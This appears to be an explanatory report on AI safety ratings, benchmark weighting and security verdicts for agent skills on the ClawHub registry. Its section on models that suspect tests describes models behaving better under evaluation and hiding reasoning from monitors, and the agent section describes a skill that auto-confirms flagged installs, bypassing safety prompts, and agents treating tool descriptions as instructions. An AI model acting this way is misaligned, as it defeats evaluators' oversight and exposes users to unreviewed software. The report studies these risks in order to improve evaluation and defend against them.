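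The card has no grade, and nobody outside the company has to check it. Companies don't have to publish test scores, and those that build on another company's model don't have to vouch for that model's safety testing. IMDA argues that universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between uses. That is a fair objection to a single pass mark, but without one, users have to compare companies' descriptions of themselves. Apple's privacy labels also relied on developers' own descriptions, and many of the labels were wrong. The opening safety statement might be as general as "can make mistakes", a warning that has had mixed results in experiments.

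### Effects on users

None of the four organisations appears to have measured whether its rating or card changes what users choose. Common Sense Media's best-known figure comes from a poll, reported in MESA's *Common Sense Media Announces New Ratings, Reviews System For AI Products* (2023), in which 82 percent of parents wanted a rating system for AI programs. This shows that parents like the idea, but they may not act on the ratings. Supermarket shoppers in France understood Nutri-Score well and still barely changed what they bought.

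A member of Singapore's parliament asked how the planned labels would shape behaviour, especially among young people. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied in May that it was still trying to find out through talks with companies. IMDA plans to monitor how companies implement the cards, but this won't show whether users read them.

### How weights decide a ranking

Any overall grade has to combine several qualities, and whoever sets the weights can decide which model wins. Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show how far apart those qualities can be. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer factual questions and may decline when they don't know. The firm calculates

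hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Models differ in how often they guess when they should admit ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59 percent at its highest effort setting, yet ranked it second on its main index of general capability.

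Both results are possible because avoiding false answers counts for only 5 percent of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The 55-point difference between Argon and Astra therefore accounts for only 2.75 points on the index.

Suppose Astra scores 60 out of 100 on everything else and Argon scores 50. These two scores are invented, but the scores for not guessing, 41 and 96, come from the real rates.

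| Weight given to not guessing | Astra's overall score | Argon's overall score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.1 | 52.3 | Astra |
| 15% | 57.2 | 56.9 | Astra |
| 20% | 56.2 | 59.2 | Argon |
| 50% | 50.5 | 73.0 | Argon |

The ranking reverses where

weight = capability gap / (capability gap + guessing gap) = 10 / (10 + 55) = 15.4%

A weight on either side of that threshold can be reasonable. A programmer whose tests catch most errors might choose a weight of 5 percent, while someone looking up the dose of a medicine might choose 50 percent. A single grade applies the same weight to both users.

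Publishing only the hallucination rate would mislead people in a different way, because it leaves out how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had the best net score, 67, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 12 percent wrong. That is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is close to Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent. A user who chose by hallucination rate alone would pass over the model with the best net score.

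ImpactBench leaves the weighting to the reader and doesn't name a best model. In the paper's own tests with different weights, the broad groups of models stayed the same, but some models next to each other in the ranking swapped places. A reader should therefore ignore small differences in rank but can put more trust in large ones.

### Models that suspect a test

A safety rating based on a model's behaviour in tests is reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

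A safety rating can understate misbehaviour if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real, but 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, evaluators will record misbehaviour in about 2.3 percent of them (0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10). If it is suspicious in only 5 percent of ordinary conversations, users will encounter misbehaviour in 9.6 percent of them, about four times the rate recorded in testing.

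A model can also suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model's test results were wrong. But its good results are weaker evidence than they would be from a model that suspected nothing. Evaluators can now rely less on a model's written reasoning to check whether suspicion changed its behavior, because the institute also found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

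This problem doesn't affect all the ratings equally. Experts judged 81 percent of a sample of ImpactBench's conversations realistic, but a model might identify the other 19 percent as tests. Common Sense Media's researchers type into the real product, so their conversations may be harder to tell from a teenager's. A company's grade for protecting whistleblowers doesn't depend on a model's behaviour.

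### Ratings that go out of date

An AI product can change overnight, after its safety has been rated. MIT Media Lab notes that updates, memory, safeguards and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) can all alter how a model behaves. Its October results included GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but by November people could use GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A good grade for an older model is weak evidence about a new one with a similar name.

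A model's hallucination rate can depend on the settings used in the test. Artificial Analysis' current page lists a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 11 percent at high effort. A revision of the test that month may explain part of the gap, but a label that named only the model would hide any effect of the setting.

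IMDA says a company should update its info card after certain changes, including switching to a different model, loosening or tightening content filters, and adding features such as web browsing. It says a minor upgrade may not need an update if it has no significant effect on capabilities or safeguards, but a company can't know that unless it tests the new version.

The way ratings are calculated can also change. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave avoiding false answers a weight of 4 percent in its index. By November, the weight was 5 percent and most of the other tests were different. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly even though the models being graded had not changed. The Future of Life Institute added two headings and one expert between its last two editions. Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three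 stayed the same, and the new headings or the new expert may explain some of these changes.

A grade relative to other models can also become outdated. In the first version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, "Good" meant about as safe as the best small open models of the time. As those models improve, a chatbot that was rated "Good" may now be below average. The grade also didn't mean that a chatbot was safe enough for a particular use, because all the models it was compared with could be unsafe.

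### Evidence that experts don't accept

A rating can be current and carefully calculated but still rest on evidence that doesn't support it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. They don't match if a buyer reads a company's grade for its safety practices as a claim about one of its models.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In one such report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their makers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined part of that report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR agreed that the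 risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A label saying "low risk" would therefore have matched METR's best guess, but the reason for that guess might not hold for the next, more capable model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The experts behind the July index had to rely mostly on public evidence and ranked Anthropic first. That ranking may still be right, because other companies could have weaker monitoring and disclose less. But a rater without access to private evidence can't easily tell a safe company from one that merely writes good reports. Automated scanners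 can read all of an agent skill's files, but their verdicts also contain errors.

### Ratings that users never read

A rating could protect users who ignore it if the person choosing their chatbot uses it. One purchasing manager may choose for 10,000 employees, all of whom would benefit if a rating led the manager to switch. If the employees chose for themselves and the rating led 1 percent of them to switch, only 100 would benefit. A manager also has more time to read the details behind a grade. But some of the developers Fischer and colleagues interviewed misread the labels, so expertise doesn't guarantee that a professional buyer will use a rating well.

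The raters intend their work for AI companies. MIT Media Lab suggests that companies test models on ImpactBench before release, and Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the organization's assessments to the crash tests that helped make cars safer. Crash tests can protect drivers who have never heard of them if manufacturers redesign cars to do well in the tests.

There is good evidence that journalists use the ratings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the July index to report that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the grades raised questions about how suppliers manage safety, but warned that they didn't certify individual models. That warning is more useful to a buyer than the grade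 alone. Press coverage shows only that the information reached people, and no data appear to show that any company changed suppliers because of the ratings.

The evidence on regulators is more limited. MIT Media Lab says its research on AI companions, which preceded the label, was a key inspiration for California's Senate Bill 243. This is the lab's own account, but it suggests that legislators will use this kind of testing.

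Developers have changed what they disclose. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026, although xAI did not respond. The answers give the public information it would otherwise lack, but companies get credit in the index for answering questions, which takes much less work than making a model safer.

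The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Low grades evidently didn't prevent this. They may still have slowed it, but researchers can't tell without similar, ungraded companies for comparison.

The strongest evidence that labels can change what producers make comes from food. Chilean manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid warnings, and Duke-NUS's *Nutri-Grade labels help cut sugary drink consumption and drive industry reformulation* (2026) reports that drink makers in Singapore cut sugar after the country introduced compulsory grades. Producers couldn't opt out of either scheme, and sugar is easy to measure. An AI company can leave a voluntary rating off its website, and may find it easier to raise its score than to improve the product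 itself. Common Sense Media acknowledges that companies can do better on a benchmark without removing the harm it is meant to measure.

Raters can check for some of this gaming by keeping part of a test secret. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its factual test and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so the models hadn't simply learned the published answers. ImpactBench publishes its scenarios and full transcripts, which lets outsiders check its grades but also gives developers material to train on.

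Common Sense Media could provide more direct evidence of whether its ratings affect developers. It shows companies its findings before publication and notes in its reports if they change a product in the meantime. It could count those changes, retest the products months later and compare them with similar products it hadn't yet assessed. It could then estimate how many harms its ratings had removed, including for families who never looked at the ratings.

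## Security verdicts on agent skills and tools

Skills appear too fast for experts to examine each one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, including 26,229 created in March alone, or about 850 a day. Other users offer little guidance, since 78 percent of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub therefore relies on automated scanners and an AI reviewer.

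### How a skill gets its verdict

When an author uploads a skill folder, ClawHub checks that its description, version number and files are in order, then runs security checks on exactly those files. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a release stays out of search and can't be installed until the security checks finish. If they find malicious content, time out or keep failing, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, it said that skills found to be merely suspicious would stay available with a warning.

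*ClawHub Security Signals*, the registry's own study, describes the three scanners in use in mid-2026. It covers the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May.

| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and web-reputation services | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 6.6% |
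| SkillSpector (made by NVIDIA) | The skill's instructions and declared abilities, using fixed rules and a language model | 48.7% |

An AI model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then assigned each skill a verdict based on the scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history. The verdict was "clean" for 61.9 percent of skills, "suspicious" for 37.8 percent and "malicious" for 0.3 percent.

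The reviewer mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together, so a "clean" verdict is closer to "matches its description" than to "low risk". Powerful access isn't counted as a fault if the skill needs and discloses it. For example, one skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the reviewer called it clean because it disclosed what it did.

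A skill can also be labeled "malicious" without attacking its user. One skill received that verdict because it openly promoted getting past websites' bot checks. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool even if it would never harm the person who installs it.

ClawHub has since changed its scanners and its wording. OpenClaw now lists a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent and no longer lists VirusTotal, which it still listed in September. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and the public summary leaves out low-confidence findings. The studies below tested the earlier set-up, so their error rates may not apply to the current verdicts.

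### Scanners that seldom agree

In the registry's study, 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, had a flag from at least one scanner. Only 468, or 0.69 percent of the total, had flags from all three, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one. The scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. For example, SkillSpector flagged 49 percent of all skills and 63 percent of those that VirusTotal flagged.

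Such low agreement is less alarming if, as *ClawHub Security Signals* argues, the scanners look for different hazards. VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills with a malicious verdict but only 13 percent of the suspicious ones, while SkillSpector flagged 7 percent of the malicious skills and 75 percent of the suspicious ones. A registry that used only one scanner would miss the hazards that scanner doesn't look for.

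This is a plausible explanation, but the study can't confirm it. The AI reviewer had seen the scanners' results before giving its verdict, so the verdict isn't an independent test of them. Xiong and Zhang point out that low overlap is ambiguous, because scanners that make a lot of random errors would also disagree. OpenClaw's developers write in the documentation for ClawScan, which combines the scanners, that their study found a combination works better than any single scanner. But the study could measure only agreement, because it included no skills that people had checked.

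Agreement also varies between studies. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined ClawHub's software-engineering skills in late June, after the registry had updated its evaluation metrics. VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged the same 19.6 percent of them, while VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4 percent and SkillSpector alone another 17.3 percent. The two agreed on 41 percent of the skills that either flagged, compared with 9 percent in the registry's study. The type of skill, the new metrics or both could explain the difference.

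Flags this common are a problem even if each one has a reason. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector's own scoring rules produced a recommendation against installing up to 45.8 percent of the skills they analysed. In the registry's study, the AI reviewer rated 41 percent of the skills that SkillSpector had flagged as clean, but more than a third of all skills were still labelled "suspicious", often enough for users to get used to the label.

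### A test against human judgment

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with people. They first compared the scanners with each other, using 61,990 skills that had usable verdicts from a language-model scanner, a static analysis scanner and VirusTotal. For 23,702 of these skills (38 percent), at least one scanner flagged the skill and at least one didn't.

To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose exact files they could recover. In an archive from 20 March, they found 276 skills that still matched the latest version in June, and they sampled 180 of these, including 100 that no scanner had flagged. Two reviewers with five and seven years' experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. The reviewers flagged 69 skills and cleared 111. Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample so that the rates below describe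 all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers judged that 24.16 percent by weight should have had a flag.

The reviewers flagged a skill if a definite concern, such as a risk to privacy or money, meant that it needed human review, whether or not it was malicious. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, so its low sensitivity is partly due to the reviewers' much broader criteria. Its sensitivity to malware alone could be far higher than 25 percent, but the audit didn't measure that.

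The 276 skills were unusual in that their developers hadn't updated them for three months. Scanners had flagged 44 percent of them, not far from the 39 percent flagged in the larger set, but the audit doesn't establish that the same error rates hold across the registry. Other reviewers might also have set a different threshold for concern.

### What a clean mark tells a user

If the audit's rates hold, a skill that no scanner has flagged still has about a 24 percent chance of needing review. Those rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills (39 percent) needed review, including about 37 of the 154 that no scanner had flagged.

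The three scanners together therefore caught about 70 of the 107, a sensitivity of 65 percent. They left about 117 of the other 169 unflagged, a specificity of 69 percent. With these figures, the formula gives

chance of needing review after no flags = 0.39 × 0.35 / (0.39 × 0.35 + 0.61 × 0.69) = 24%

This matches the audit's result, as expected. The formula also gives the result for a registry with more or fewer problem skills, if the scanners performed equally well there.

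| Share of all skills that need review | After no flags | After at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 11% | 34% |
| 39% (the audit) | 24% | 57% |
| 60% | 43% | 76% |

Whatever the base rate, a flag roughly doubles the odds that a skill needs review (0.65 / 0.31 = 2.1), and the absence of flags roughly halves them (0.35 / 0.69 = 0.51), so the scan results are useful but modest evidence. The table doesn't apply exactly to ClawHub's "clean" verdict, because the AI reviewer can overrule the scanners in either direction.

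Most users probably care more about whether a skill is malicious than whether it needs review. Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites an early audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent, while the registry itself had labeled 0.3 percent of skills malicious by the end of May.

Suppose the scanners catch malicious skills at the same rates as they catch skills that need review. An unflagged skill would then have a 6.5 percent chance of being malicious if 12 percent of all skills were malicious, and a 0.15 percent chance if 0.3 percent were. A user who accepts a risk of up to 5 percent would refuse the skill in the first case and install it in the second, with or without the mark. The mark would change this user's decision only if between about 5 and 9 percent of all skills were malicious, and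 ClawHub's listings don't show that percentage.

### Flags that disappear in context

Scanners usually examine a skill on its own, which can make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. For example, a skill that reads saved passwords is alarming by itself but makes more sense as part of a password manager's own project. To test how much this context matters, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills in March 2026 from three directories and the code-hosting site GitHub (*Context Matters*, 2026).

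They began with skills that both a Cisco scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analyser had rated as risky. From these, they randomly sampled 3,000 that were part of a GitHub project and were able to copy the project for 2,887 of them. An AI model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code. After this check, only 15 of the 2,887 skills (0.52 percent) remained suspicious.

The other 99.48 percent were not necessarily safe. A case stayed suspicious only if the project looked suspicious. The AI model read at most three of the project's code files, 100 lines from each. The same person often writes both the skill and the project, so a match between them isn't independent evidence of honesty.

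Two researchers also examined 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, so it is unlikely that a large share were harmful. But if 15 percent were harmful, a random sample of 18 would still include no harmful projects about 5 percent of the time.

These results don't necessarily contradict the human audit, in which reviewers agreed with two-thirds of the language-model scanner's flags, because the two studies measured different things. A skill that can publish posts without asking first may need review even if it belongs to an honest, well-documented project. A flag on that skill would count as correct in the audit but as a false alarm in the context test. The studies also covered different skills, because Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub out of the context test for lack of project information. Their 0.52 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how many of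 ClawHub's "suspicious" verdicts are mistaken.

Checking the whole sample cost about $24, or less than a cent per skill, which is cheap enough for directories to use. The check could make warnings rarer and more specific, and a listing could show users how a skill fits into its project as well as a verdict.

Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills, listed in two other directories, whose files were in abandoned GitHub projects that a stranger could have taken over. If that happened, a verdict on the old files would not apply to the new ones. ClawHub stores the files itself, which reduces this risk.

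### Do verdicts change what people install?

No published study appears to have compared a skill's downloads before and after its verdict changed, so the available evidence is indirect. If users avoided skills with bad verdicts, popular skills should have better verdicts than the rest.

On Skills.sh, another directory that displays scan results, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 19.3 percent of all skills and 16.2 percent of those with more than 1,000 installs. *SkillProbe* (2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. It found that 30.4 percent broke at least one of its security rules and that the mix of verdicts was about the same at every level of popularity.

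These figures suggest that popularity is a poor guide to safety, but they are weak evidence about whether labels change users' decisions. Many of the installs may have happened before the directories displayed any verdict. Popular skills may also be flagged more often because they do more. The verdicts in *SkillProbe* came from its own audit, so users couldn't have responded to them.

A skill can also spread widely before anyone acts. Rotifer, which makes a rival scanner, reports that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub had 311,000 downloads before it left the directory. A better label or a removal could help people who had already installed it only if ClawHub also notified them.

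ClawHub could use its own records to study whether security verdicts change what users download. When it changes scanners, some skills get a new verdict even though their files are the same. ClawHub could compare downloads of these skills over the next few weeks with downloads of similar skills whose verdicts didn't change. It would have to exclude downloads by automated programs, which may never load the listing.

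Software developers have long faced a similar choice when they pick packages of other people's code. Many projects display badges, such as one showing that the code passes its tests. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) studied npm, the main directory of JavaScript packages. Developers surveyed said they tended not to consider badges, but packages with more badges were more likely to be among the most widely chosen. Download counts and stars were much more strongly associated with being widely chosen.

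Developers may respond to badges without realising it. But conscientious developers may add more badges and also write better packages, in which case the badges needn't have persuaded anyone.

A randomised experiment can separate these explanations. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages to receive extra "social proof", meaning signs that other people use or like something, and found no impact on downloads. This is better evidence about cause and effect than the npm study, but it tested signs of popularity, not safety, and with only 100 packages treated, a modest effect would be hard to detect. Neither study shows how people respond to a malware warning.

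### Badges that identify the publisher

Many directories also mark publishers as "verified", which users could easily mistake for a safety check. Docker, whose software directory now includes tool servers and AI agents, says its Verified Publisher badge means that staff have confirmed publishers are who they claim to be. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* describes a similar badge for apps, which an organisation gets by proving that it owns its web domain, confirming its email address and requiring its members to use two-factor authentication. Neither badge requires anyone to inspect the code.

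Knowing the publisher's identity is still useful because it makes impersonation harder, and a company with a reputation to protect has more to lose from a harmful product. But an honest publisher can make mistakes or lose control of an account, and verified publishers have released harmful browser extensions. On ClawHub, a genuine tool for controlling a television, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, received a "suspicious" verdict. The tool included ways to send commands that its description didn't properly disclose.

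The word "verified" also has more than one meaning. NVIDIA uses it for skills that have been scanned, reviewed and digitally signed, so the label covers the skill as well as its publisher. A user who learns the word from NVIDIA and then sees it on Docker's site may assume that someone has checked the software.

ClawHub limits this confusion by stopping authors from using "verified", "audited", "trusted" and similar words as topic tags.

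Self-description is a similar problem for tool servers. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server attach hints to its tools, for example that a tool only reads data or may delete something. An application can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. But the server's author writes the hints, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to check them. Under the protocol, applications are supposed to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

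A wrong hint can do more harm than a wrong badge, because a badge on a listing leaves the decision to the user, while a hint that labels a tool as read-only may lead an application to run it without asking. As with Apple's privacy labels, the error may simply be the author's mistake.

### When an agent reads the label

A person doesn't always read the listing, because users can ask an agent to find and install a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues note that agents might also discover skills by themselves. The case for short labels rests on people's limited attention, but an agent can read the full audit report in seconds and compare it with the user's instructions.

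An agent can also keep the user from seeing a warning. ClawHub audited a skill that installs other skills and reported a medium-severity problem. The skill advertised that it could automatically confirm installations, including those ClawHub had flagged as suspicious, but didn't disclose that this might bypass safety prompts. All 64 VirusTotal engines that scanned the same files rated them clean.

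Warnings that interrupt an installation depend on a person being there to read them. When OpenClaw's install command asks for a skill's name, an agent can type it immediately, so the step adds no protection unless the agent considers the warning or passes it on to a person. ClawHub's separate command-line program also has a setting that turns prompts off, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*. Automated scripts need this setting, but it may also keep people from seeing prompts meant for them.

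Agents may also find it harder than people do to tell who is making a claim. A person can see that ClawHub's verdict is separate from the author's description on the page, but an agent may receive both as plain text. *ClawHub Security Signals* warns that agents may even treat tool descriptions as instructions. A registry could reduce the confusion by sending its verdict in a separate field that authors can't edit, but the agent would still have to give that field more weight than the author's claims.

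Researchers could test how security verdicts affect what agents do by offering them several skills that do the same job and randomly changing the verdicts. Some verdicts should be wrong, and some descriptions should include the author's claim that the skill is safe. The results would show whether agents prefer skills with favorable verdicts, whether they check the files, and whether they tell the user before installing a skill with a warning.
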